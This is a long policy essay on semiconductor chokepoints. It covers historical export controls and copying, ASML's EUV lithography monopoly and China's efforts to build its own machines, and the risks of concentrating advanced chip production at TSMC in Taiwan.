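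Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were already selling similar machines in violation of the rules. Lind and Mastanduno quote the French as saying that their machines were only slightly above the limit and that CoCom did not work very well anyway. When the United States discovered Toshiba's sale in 1987, it imposed sanctions on the Norwegian and Japanese suppliers. Galeev and Sastry note that no other evasion provoked such a strong response, although smugglers had also diverted chipmaking equipment and powerful computers. They attribute the severity partly to American fears of Japanese competition.

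Washington had already damaged the alliance by punishing its partners. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions that also applied to European firms working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfill their contracts. These allies all saw the Soviet Union as a military threat and did at most 10 percent of their trade with the Warsaw Pact, while today's chip suppliers have far more to lose in China.

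#### Why the Soviet Union stayed behind

Lind and Mastanduno blame the Soviet economic system for keeping the country behind even though it obtained so much Western technology. Factory managers had quotas to meet, and introducing a new process put the quota at risk. Soviet buyers of British chemical equipment once made the exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. Soviet engineers copied Western chip designs, but by the time they had reproduced a production line, the industry had moved on. Galeev and Sastry add that Soviet agencies competed for the same smuggled goods. A truck factory, military plants, the state travel agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer.

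This explanation is convincing but incomplete, and some of Lind and Mastanduno's own evidence counts against it. They cite a Pentagon estimate, based on documents from a KGB informant, that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years in the mid-1980s. If stolen technology could halve the gap, access mattered a great deal, and tighter controls would have preserved more of the lead. The estimate may be too high, since the Pentagon was campaigning for stricter controls at the time. But in 1978 a Pentagon official also gave the controls some of the credit for an American lead in electronics that he estimated at two to five years, and the economist Philip Hanson, who studied the question in detail, thought the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities.

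The effects of the economic system and the embargo are also hard to separate. Brow quotes a 1985 CIA report that attributes Soviet dependence on foreign technology to weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, secrecy and isolation from the West. The embargo contributed to that isolation. Smuggled machines usually arrived without training, spare parts or repair support from the supplier. The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale was so valuable partly because it included the suppliers' help.

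The embargo therefore seems to have added a few years to a lag that would have existed anyway. Those years mattered because chips improved so quickly that each delayed copy was obsolete by the time it was produced. A country that could improve on what it obtained would have lost much less from the delay.

### Has complexity made copying slower?

Some scholars expect technological leads to last longer now than they once did. In the nineteenth century one skilled mechanic could take an industry abroad, but no single person could do that with a modern fighter aircraft. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that copying them is much harder than it used to be, even with globalization and hacking. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter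 of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of code, whereas the F-35 has 5.6 million. Each additional part can interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

Complex technologies are hard to copy for two reasons. A country needs a very advanced industry to use even a stolen design. It also needs knowledge that the design doesn't contain, because much of what engineers know comes from trial and error and is spread across large teams. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a single defector could reveal only a fraction of how to build it. Even the original maker can lose this kind of knowledge. When the United States tried to reproduce a nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank, it had few records of the process and almost all the experts had left. It succeeded only after ten years and more than $90 million.

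Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship whose speed and heavy guns made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade, and its naval leadership had obstructed research on turbines and long-range gunnery. Germany still matched the new design within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets hit their targets at nearly the same rate.

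China had much more help in copying the F-22, a US stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Hackers took about 50 terabytes of data, including American fighter designs, and China also obtained the wreck of an F-117 stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999. China's stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about two decades after work began. Gilli and Gilli considered it clearly inferior to the F-22. Small wings near the nose made it easier to detect by radar, and it flew with underpowered engines because the intended ones were still failing. One had exploded in a ground test in 2015, even though China had spent about $22 billion on engine development in five years.

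#### Replies to the argument

The comparison exaggerates the effect of complexity because the two imitators started from different positions. Germany was new to battleships, but its steel and chemical industries were among the best in the world, and Gilli and Gilli themselves credit the German firm Krupp with better armor than its British competitor. China in the 1990s was a poor country whose aircraft industry had mostly built Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. China probably needed some of the extra time because it started further behind.

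Political scientists objected that a sufficiently determined state will find a way to catch up. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), who interviewed both authors for *The Diplomat*, that determination cannot replace experience, noting that China had been working on this type of engine since the 1980s. Another critic, Robert Farley, observed that China might be behind the United States but was ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that being second may be worth little when one side is trying to hide and the other is trying to detect it. A few badly tightened fasteners, for example, can reveal a stealth aircraft to radar.

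Events since 2019 have weakened their case. China had built about 50 J-20s by the end of that year (Newdick 2026, *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*). One specialist estimates that it had received around 500 by mid-2026, while the United States has 185 F-22s and no longer makes them. New J-20s use Chinese engines, and since late 2024 China has flown two next-generation fighter designs. *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, from the British defense institute RUSI, concludes that Chinese air power threatens Western forces more than it did in 2020. The J-20 may still be inferior to the F-22, but China can now build it in large numbers, which can make up for some inferiority. Complexity gave the United States perhaps 12 years before a rival fielded a comparable aircraft, compared with the three to five years Britain had with the battleship.

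When a lead ends also depends on how it is defined. Brow dates the American advantage in stealth from 1984 to 2002, but picks 2002 because a think tank published its first papers that year on strategies for keeping American forces out of a region. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Chinese Perceptions of Stealth* says the advantage has lasted more than four decades. How long a rival took to get a working equivalent is easier to establish than either of these durations. Brow's remaining case, early-warning radar, doesn't belong with the others because Britain and Germany both had radar before the war. Britain's advantage came from connecting its radar to fighter squadrons and command posts.

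### The leads compared with EUV machines and accelerators

| Technology | Holder | Length of the lead | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkwright's spinning machines | Britain | 13 years to the German mill, 19 to the American one | Copied designs and emigrant workers |
| Atomic bomb | United States | 4 years | A Soviet crash program, spying and new sources of ore |
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain | 3 to 5 years | Germany's strong heavy industry |
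| Computers and chips under CoCom | United States and allies | 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s, 4 to 6 in the mid-1980s | Still in place when the Soviet Union collapsed |
| F-22-type stealth fighter | United States | About 12 years until China fielded a rival, which was still inferior | Chinese development, aided by espionage |

EUV lithography machines most resemble the stealth fighter. Their makers must get a huge number of parts to work together with extreme precision, and much of the necessary knowledge is spread across teams at several companies, so no one could rebuild one from memory as Slater did with textile machinery. Experienced people can still spare a competitor some of the trial and error, and Lind and Mastanduno report that Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, has hired many former employees of ASML and other equipment makers. Like Britain's export ban, a ban on exporting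 EUV machines also gives customers who can't buy them a reason to pay for domestic ones, even if those are worse at first.

Accelerators are closer to the computers that CoCom tried to control. Manufacturers sell them in large numbers to commercial buyers, they are small enough to smuggle, and better ones appear so often that a stolen batch helps only for a few years. A determined buyer can also make up for poor quality with quantity, which is the weakness that defeated the uranium-buying program. Lind and Mastanduno quote an expert's estimate that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version weakened for export, to do the work of 1,000 H100s. The extra chips are expensive and use more electricity, but the firm can still train its model, whereas a stealth aircraft with a flaw in its skin may not survive its first mission.

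The American monopoly on the atomic bomb ended for good once the Soviet Union had a working bomb, but a country that matches today's accelerator or EUV machine may find that the leader has already built a better one. Continual improvement in chips helped keep the Soviet Union behind, but so did an economy that struggled to build on the technology it acquired. China's economy has this problem far less. Its companies supply about 80 percent of the world's solar-cell exports and lithium-ion batteries, and they started in both industries by learning from foreigners.

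## Lithography machines and the Dutch monopoly

In 2025, Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* found that China had a potential challenger to the global leaders in equipment for every step of chipmaking except lithography. The Dutch company ASML still has a monopoly on EUV lithography machines, which it can't sell to China.

### How an EUV machine prints a chip

A lithography machine is a projector that shrinks its image. Light picks up a circuit pattern from a mask, and the machine's optics reduce the pattern and focus it on a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The machine then shifts the wafer and prints the next copy. A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the narrowest line that a machine can print in a dense pattern:

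narrowest line = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the manufacturing process and can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. Immersion DUV machines, the preceding generation, use 193-nanometer light and have an aperture of 1.35, so their resolution limit is about 36 nanometers. Standard EUV machines have a smaller aperture, 0.33, but their 13.5-nanometer light lowers the limit to about 10 nanometers.

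The EUV light comes from molten tin. According to ASML, a generator shoots tiny droplets of it through a vacuum chamber at 70 meters per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that emits the light. This happens 50,000 times a second. A curved mirror collects the light, while a flow of gas carries away stray tin that would damage the mirror, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*.

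Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. According to *ASML* (Frontier | Winston, 2026), each mirror has up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, because a single layer reflects only about 1 percent of the light. The full stack reflects at most 70 percent, so after about eleven reflections, no more than 2 percent of the light (0.7¹¹) is left. The German company Zeiss polishes the mirrors so finely that if one were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be a tenth of a millimeter high.

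The mask is also a mirror, and the optics print its pattern at a quarter of the original size. The wafer lies on a moving stage. According to ASML's *A 20-year dream becomes reality*, the stage positions the wafer to within a quarter of a nanometer, roughly the width of an atom, and corrects its position 20,000 times a second.

Because so little light reaches the wafer, the power of the source largely determines how fast the machine works. The breakthrough was a 250-watt source, which let a machine process 125 wafers an hour, according to the company history *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022).

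### Why only one company sells them

ASML kept developing EUV long after the technology was supposed to be ready. Three US national laboratories did much of the early research for a group of companies led by Intel, and ASML started its own program in 1997. Jos Benschop, who launched it, once predicted volume production by 2006. The first products with EUV-made chips, two Samsung phones, came out in 2019. By then ASML had spent more than €6 billion on research. It couldn't pay for all of this from its own revenue, so in 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 23 percent of the company for €3.85 billion and promised another €1.38 billion for research. Nikon and Canon, its Japanese competitors in older machines, never brought an EUV machine to market.

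An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components (Low, Turner and Dean, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, AI Futures Project, 2026), and ASML buys most of them from other companies. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* counts 5,100 suppliers. That figure covers everything the company buys, so it exaggerates how hard the machine is to copy, though people often cite it as proof of the difficulty. In 2019, when ASML had about 5,000 suppliers, only around 790 of them provided anything related to its products.

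The main obstacle to building a rival to ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines is a small group of suppliers that no other company can replace, such as the German firms Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, which makes the lasers. ASML has tied the most important suppliers to itself. It bought Cymer, the American developer of its light source, in 2013, and a 24.9 percent stake in Zeiss's chip-optics subsidiary in 2016. Its contracts forbid core suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that most people who worked on the light source have no idea how the optics work. A competitor would therefore have to hire or train several separate groups of specialists and then get their parts to work together.

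EUV machines are also few, expensive and enormous. ASML delivered 48 of them in 2025, and heise's *Lithography systems* gives the price of a standard one as €170 million to €200 million. The newest type, called High-NA for its larger numerical aperture, weighs 150 tonnes. Smugglers can hide accelerators in other cargo, but they could hardly hide an EUV machine, and a stolen one would be of little use without ASML's engineers. Governments can therefore know where practically every EUV machine is, and can keep track of them far better than they can chips.

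### Making 7 nm chips with older machines

China can still make fairly advanced chips with immersion DUV machines. These have a layer of very pure water between the lens and the wafer, which allows a larger aperture than air would. Factories use multipatterning to print lines closer together than one exposure permits. They split a dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and print them one after another on the same layer, with each new set of lines falling between the earlier ones.

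This is enough to reach the 7 nm node. A node is a generation of manufacturing processes, and its name no longer refers to the size of any part of the chip. TSMC used immersion DUV when it began 7 nm production in 2018.

Multipatterning reduces both output and yield, the share of chips that work. A layer that needs four exposures occupies the lithography machine about four times as long as a layer that needs one, so a factory with the same equipment finishes fewer wafers. The exposures must also line up almost perfectly, and every extra step adds a chance of error. If each extra step ruined 2 percent of the chips, ten extra steps would ruin about 18 percent.

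The problem gets worse at finer nodes. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has tried to reach 5 nm with multipatterning but apparently hasn't achieved a viable yield. *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China's Commercial Chip Rise* (Sohail, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Zeiss doubts low-yield multipatterning can keep China competitive in the long run. Zeiss has an interest in saying so, since it makes the mirrors for EUV machines. But China could use multipatterning even if it isn't profitable, because a government that badly wants AI chips can pay for the wasted wafers, although it can't get more wafers out of the machines it has.

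### What the export controls have blocked

In 2019, SMIC was about to receive China's first EUV machine when American pressure led the Dutch government to block the sale. No EUV machine has entered China since.

The United States and the Netherlands restricted immersion DUV machines later and less completely than EUV machines. They blocked many advanced models and limited which Chinese factories could buy them. Chinese companies imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, by Low, Turner and Dean's count, and a third of the machines ASML sold in 2025 still went to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Some factories can still buy the NXT:1980Di, an immersion model capable of 7 nm production, though the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would end that.

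Stopping these sales now would leave China with the machines it has already bought. A well-maintained ASML machine can last for decades, and Chinese engineers can also study it. Industry executives told Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies often buy foreign equipment to take it apart rather than to make chips with it. Governments still have some influence over the ASML machines already in China, because they could forbid the company to service them.

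### China's own machines

China has been trying to build lithography machines since 2002, when it set up Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) for the purpose. SMEE has sold simple machines for packaging chips, but it has had little success with the more demanding machines that print circuits. It had a prototype for 90 nm chips by 2011 but has sold hardly any of these machines since. One equipment executive told Nikkei Asia about a customer whose SMEE machine had been in the factory for a year and still didn't work properly. As long as Chinese factories could buy from ASML, they had little reason to put up with such problems.

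The export controls gave Chinese companies a reason to turn to domestic lithography machines. In 2025 SMIC began testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. In July 2026 an unnamed source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, was mass-producing immersion machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026).

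About five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027 are too few to count as mass production. ASML makes 130 a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five by the end of July and that factories had started testing them at 28 nm. That process is several generations behind 7 nm, but the tests are the first sign that Chinese factories may use domestic machines to print circuits.

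The EUV program is much further behind. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a government project involving Huawei had built a prototype that generates EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The engineers used parts from old ASML machines and parts that middlemen had bought secondhand from ASML's suppliers. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and rebuild them. People in the project said the prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees.

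In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source that, by its own estimate, consists of 90 percent Chinese parts. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* reports a listed output of more than 15 watts. ASML needed 250 watts for volume production in 2018. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that ASML's most powerful source in industrial use now produces 600 watts and that the company has demonstrated 1,000. If output scales with power, 15 watts would be enough for seven or eight wafers an hour. The comparison is rough, because Langdao doesn't say where in the system it measured the light. Its staff expect mass production of the light source, though not of a complete machine, in three to five years.

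China has political reasons to announce such prototypes early. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks it may want to convince the United States that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, another Korean professor, points out that state-funded projects have to show results. Both spoke to Jo (2026) for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

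ASML has reasons to play down the same progress. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reports that Fouquet said in October 2026 that Chinese lithography companies had made no significant progress and lacked drive. The remark about drive is hard to believe, because China's main chip investment fund has $48 billion for its current phase and names lithography as a target. Fouquet also needs to reassure shareholders, since ASML's share price fell 8 percent on the first report of the Chinese immersion machines.

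### From a prototype to a working factory

ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but the first products made with the technology did not go on sale until 13 years later. Speed was a large part of the problem. ASML's *EUV light source engineers win Leibinger international award* reports that the company's production machines process wafers 2,500 times as fast as the first prototype did. If a production machine processes 125 wafers an hour, the prototype would have needed about 20 hours per wafer. A factory also needs the machine to run day after day and to align each layer precisely over thousands of wafers.

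Much of the remaining work happens at the chipmaker. Masks, photoresists and design software all have to change to suit the new machine, and a change in one affects the others. Even after ASML had a machine that basically worked, its customers needed one or two generations of chips to learn how to use it. ASML could draw on TSMC, Samsung and Intel, then the best chipmakers in the world, for this work.

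Chinese toolmakers have weaker partners. SMIC is far smaller than TSMC, and if many of its most advanced wafers fail for reasons unrelated to lithography, its engineers will find it harder to tell which failures the lithography machine caused. Export controls also deny Chinese factories some of the best etching and measuring equipment. Chinese producers have less than 1 percent of the market for the photoresists that DUV machines use, and have barely started on those for EUV.

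Chinese factories now accept losses that a commercial chipmaker would normally avoid. Nikkei Asia reported that SMIC and the memory maker CXMT have kept using domestic equipment despite the significant drops in yield it has caused. This gives Chinese toolmakers the practice they lacked while their customers preferred foreign machines.

### Forecasts of a commercial Chinese machine

In June 2026, Low, Turner and Dean made the most detailed public forecast of when Chinese immersion DUV machines capable of 7 nm, and Chinese EUV machines capable of 5 nm, would enter large-scale commercial use. They estimated the timing from how long similar projects took, but this reference class has essentially one member, ASML.

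They answered in two ways. The industry method takes the year China started and adds the time the technology took to mature the first time. The product method finds the old ASML machine most like China's best one and adds the years ASML needed from there.

| Machine and method | Start of the precedent | Years to commercial use | Chinese start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, industry (early) | First DUV research machine, 1988 | 30 | Founding of SMEE, 2002 | 2032 |
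| Immersion DUV, industry (late) | ASML's first DUV machine, 1991 | 27 | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, product | ASML's machines of 2007 | 8 to 11 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 to 2036 |
| EUV, industry | American research consortium, 1997 | 23 | National plan of 2015 or bigger push of 2021 | 2038 to 2044 |
| EUV, product | ASML's prototypes of 2006 to 2008 | 12 to 14 | Prototype reported by Reuters, 2025 | 2037 to 2039 |

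Low, Turner and Dean conclude that forecasts should start from the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, and then adjust for how China's situation differs from ASML's.

Several differences favor China. Its engineers know which approach worked, so they can skip dead ends such as the xenon light source that ASML tried before tin. China can also steal designs and hire ASML's staff. ASML's suppliers had to worry about whether EUV would be profitable, while Chinese suppliers have state funding and guaranteed demand. AI could write some of the software and replace some physical experiments with simulations, so AI progress could weaken this chokepoint. A research group linked to Tsinghua University is also trying to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator, which could replace the tin source, but that work is at an early stage. China's suppliers and chipmakers are inexperienced,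 which is the main reason to expect a later date.

The industry method is the weaker of the two, at least for immersion DUV. The 27 to 30 years it counts reflect more than the difficulty of building the machine, because nobody was trying to make 7 nm chips in 1991 and lithography improved step by step along with the rest of the industry. A country that already knows its goal doesn't have to repeat every step at the original pace. The product method avoids this problem, but it depends on using a few news reports to match a secret Chinese prototype to a particular ASML model.

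A single precedent also can't show whether ASML was unusually fast or slow. The ranges in the table come from different choices of starting and ending dates, not from differences between real projects, so they probably make the forecast look more certain than it is. One reader of the AI Futures Project post objected that the upper limit should be "never", because nothing guarantees that China will succeed, while another expected a huge speedup from skipping ASML's dead ends.

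Most of the apparent disagreement with other forecasts comes from different definitions of success. The bank UBS expects China to be able to make immersion DUV machines in volume within two to five years (2028 to 2031), according to now Finance's *半導體丨瑞銀:中國光刻技術十年內難媲美艾司摩爾頂尖設備*. That is well before the mid-2030s, but Aishengna could meet UBS's standard with 28 nm machines, whereas Low, Turner and Dean are asking about 7 nm production at scale. The two forecasts nearly agree on EUV. UBS studied Chinese patents, judged that China is about where ASML was in 2004, and thinks a real substitute for ASML's machines is unlikely within ten years.

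Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis sounds more optimistic about China. In March 2026 he predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. But ASML's EUV machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so his prediction is compatible with commercial production in the late 2030s.

ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. According to the Chinese article *对华禁售EUV光刻机 美欧成最大输家* (2026), the head of Zeiss's semiconductor business thinks it reasonable to assume that a Chinese EUV machine is 15 years away, but admits that outsiders can hardly judge the Chinese teams' progress.

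None of these forecasters expects China to produce chips commercially with its own EUV machines before 2030. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the forecasts aren't independent. UBS measures China against ASML's history, as do Low, Turner and Dean, and two of the other three estimates come from ASML and its closest supplier. Still, anyone who predicts commercial Chinese EUV within five years has to explain how China could so quickly finish a stage that took ASML more than a decade. China's progress in immersion DUV is much harder to predict, and the best evidence will be how many of Aishengna's machines are in regular production by 2028.

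### A delay in volume

By controlling lithography machines, the United States and its allies can delay China for a long time, probably until the second half of the 2030s for EUV. Until then, China can make advanced chips, but not in the quantity or quality that EUV allows. The first successful Chinese EUV machine wouldn't end the delay, since China would need dozens to compete with the hundreds ASML has already shipped. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) also reports that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028, and that demand is growing faster than that.

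The delay affects only future chips. Once an accelerator exists, ASML and the Dutch government have no direct control over it and can't tell who is using it or for what. The monopoly also doesn't restrain American AI developers, because their chips come from factories that are free to buy EUV machines. A government that wants to influence where finished chips go has to work through the companies that make and sell them.

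## Taiwan's chip factories

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips, largely in Taiwan. Governments therefore have few factories to watch, but a war or a large enough earthquake could cut off most of the supply at once.

### Why one company and one island

When TSMC opened in 1987, with money from Taiwan's government, most chip companies designed and manufactured their own chips. TSMC manufactured chips for other companies and sold none under its own name, so competing designers could trust it with their plans, and start-ups such as Nvidia could enter the business without building a factory. Their combined orders let TSMC buy equipment that few of them could have afforded alone.

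This mattered more as factories became more expensive. According to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company raised its 2026 investment budget to $60–64 billion. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching full production now takes five to seven years. More than 20 companies made leading-edge chips in the early 2000s, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to make them. TSMC has by far the most outside customers of the three.

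High volume also makes a factory better at its work. A simple model of yield assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random:

yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

The processor in a large accelerator covers about 8 square centimeters. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about 45 percent of the processors are flawless, and with 0.2 defects, only 20 percent are. A newcomer with twice TSMC's defect rate would therefore get less than half as many flawless processors from each wafer, although designers can rescue some damaged ones by switching off the faulty parts. Engineers find the causes of defects by processing many wafers, so the factory with the most orders tends to improve fastest, and its better yield then attracts more orders. Customers also can't switch manufacturers quickly. Wei said that preparing a product for a new process takes about five years.

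TSMC starts new processes in Taiwan because its research laboratories and many of its engineers and suppliers are there. Factories abroad cost more to run. In October 2026 the company expected them to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next several years, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026).

In the third quarter of 2026, 79 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue came from chips made at 7 nm or finer. High-performance computing, which includes accelerators but also ordinary processors and network chips, accounted for 68 percent of the company's total revenue. TSMC does not publish what share of the world's accelerators it makes, but Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on it to make theirs.

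Handel Jones, who runs the research firm International Business Strategies, provides the best recent figure for production outside Taiwan. He estimates that TSMC makes about 30,000 advanced wafers a month in Arizona and 250,000 to 300,000 in Taiwan, according to SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times article. Jones calls the Arizona output 10 to 12 percent of TSMC's global supply, but the share is 9 to 11 percent when the total includes Arizona. The Arizona wafers also use an older process.

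### What the concentration gives governments

An accelerator's designer has to give the factory the complete circuit pattern, and the factory knows how many wafers it prints with that pattern. A government that wanted to count new accelerators could start with the production records of TSMC and a few packaging plants. TSMC has also sent teams to check the construction and power supply of American data centers, because it doesn't want to expand its factories for chips that end up in storage. Regulators could ask for similar information, though TSMC is looking for exaggerated orders rather than forbidden users. TSMC usually sells to the chip's designer and can be deceived about who will receive the chips, as it was when processors it had made reached Huawei.

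While demand for its wafers exceeds supply, TSMC also helps determine who can expand by choosing which customers get them. In January 2026 its management described its wafer supply as the main bottleneck for AI, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

The United States can restrict exports from these factories through the foreign direct product rule. The rule lets the Commerce Department require a license for a chip made abroad if the maker used certain American technology or software, or if essential equipment in the factory derives from American technology. It applies only to particular buyers, destinations or types of chip. Manufacturers can't easily avoid the rule, because all advanced factories use equipment from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research.

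In 2020 the United States used the rule against Huawei, then one of TSMC's largest customers, and TSMC stopped supplying it that September. In 2022 the United States extended the approach to advanced AI chips bound for China. In January 2025 it told contract manufacturers to presume that processors made at 16 nm or below were controlled AI chips unless an approved designer or packaging company could show otherwise. Putting the burden of proof on a few companies that depend on American equipment is much easier than searching cargo.

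The rule doesn't cover American developers, because a chip sent from Taiwan to a data center in Texas needs no export license.

### What could stop production

#### Invasion

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely China is to invade Taiwan. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2023 that Xi Jinping had ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to invade. The Council on Foreign Relations considers an attack almost certain if Taiwan formally declared independence. USIP's *Costly Conflict* says it is unclear how much Xi would sacrifice to change the status quo.

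Bloomberg Economics calculated in February 2026 that a war over Taiwan involving the United States would cost the world $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 percent of its output, in the first year. According to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*, output would fall by 40 percent in Taiwan, 11 percent in China and 6.6 percent in the United States. These figures include the effects of lost trade, financial shocks and chip shortages. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) cites studies of the effects on chips alone, which estimated that a major disruption in Taiwan would raise American prices for logic chips, which process data, by more than 50 percent.

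Recovery would take years if the factories were badly damaged. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, with its Taiwanese engineers available to help. Equipment supply would also limit recovery, since replacing a hundred EUV machines would take about two years of ASML's deliveries at the 2025 rate.

#### Blockade

A blockade could stop production without damaging a single factory. China could also start with a milder step, such as a "quarantine" in which its coast guard inspects ships and turns some away. Chinese forces have rehearsed parts of a blockade in large exercises since 2022, which shows preparation but not intent. Finished chips are light and valuable enough to export by air, so China would also have to close the airports to stop them from leaving. Fuel and chemicals are much harder to bring in by air.

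Estimates of the cost vary with what they include. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* (2024) cites a Rhodium Group estimate that chip-using industries would lose about $1.6 trillion in a year-long blockade. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* describes an earlier Bloomberg model that put the loss at about 5 percent of world output.

If the factories kept power and staff, they could resume work fairly soon after a short blockade. But an advanced wafer takes about three months or more to make, so finished chips would arrive some time after the factories restarted. No one has restarted an industry of this size after a year's shutdown, so any estimate of recovery from a long blockade is a guess.

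#### Earthquake

Earthquakes are the most likely cause of an interruption and so far the least damaging. In 1999 a magnitude 7.6 earthquake in central Taiwan cut power to the chip factories in Hsinchu, about 100 kilometers away, and stopped production for days. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC restored more than 70 percent of its equipment within ten hours. A smaller earthquake near its Tainan factories in January 2025 ruined more wafers, and TSMC put its losses at about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million), far below 1 percent of a year's revenue.

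This record is reassuring about earthquakes like these, but none of them struck directly beneath a main production site, and Hsinchu lies near active faults. TSMC's other clusters, in Taichung, Tainan and Kaohsiung, are far enough away that one earthquake probably wouldn't disable them all for long.

#### Imported energy and materials

Taiwan imports more than 95 percent of its energy. Natural gas generates close to half of its electricity, and the island usually has less than two weeks' supply in storage. It closed its last operating nuclear reactor in 2025. TSMC alone uses nearly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, and its management told investors in January that its first concern about electricity for AI was Taiwan's power supply. In a shortage, the government could give chip factories priority only by cutting power to other users.

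Shortages of materials are usually easier to survive. In 2022 Russia's invasion stopped production at Ukrainian companies that had supplied about half of the neon for the world's chipmaking lasers. Chipmakers kept producing by using their stocks, recycling more gas and finding other suppliers. But they had open shipping routes, and a blockade of Taiwan would cut off fuel, photoresists, gases and spare parts at the same time.

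### Proposals to disable the factories

In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in the US Army journal *Parameters* that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. They argued that a credible threat would make Taiwan less attractive to conquer. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. Taiwan's defense minister at the time rejected the idea of Americans blowing them up. No government has published a plan to destroy the factories.

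Disabling the factories may not require explosives. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable its EUV machines in Taiwan remotely and had told Dutch officials so. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invader could not operate the factories because they need constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, software and spare parts. *War on the Rocks* argues that this dependence would make an invasion self-defeating as a way to obtain chips. If TSMC needed nothing from abroad, China could seize the factories and jump straight to the technological frontier.

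China could still gain from an invasion that left the factories useless to everyone, because the United States would lose its main source of accelerators. China might also hope to take the industry without a battle, a possibility that *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) examines. A political settlement could leave the staff and machines in place, but foreign governments could still forbid their companies to supply the factories.

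### Do the factories deter an attack?

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chips protect it. China would hesitate to attack because its own industry needs the chips, and the United States would be more willing to defend Taiwan because American companies need them. Export controls weaken China's reason to hesitate, and moving production to Arizona weakens the American reason to defend the island.

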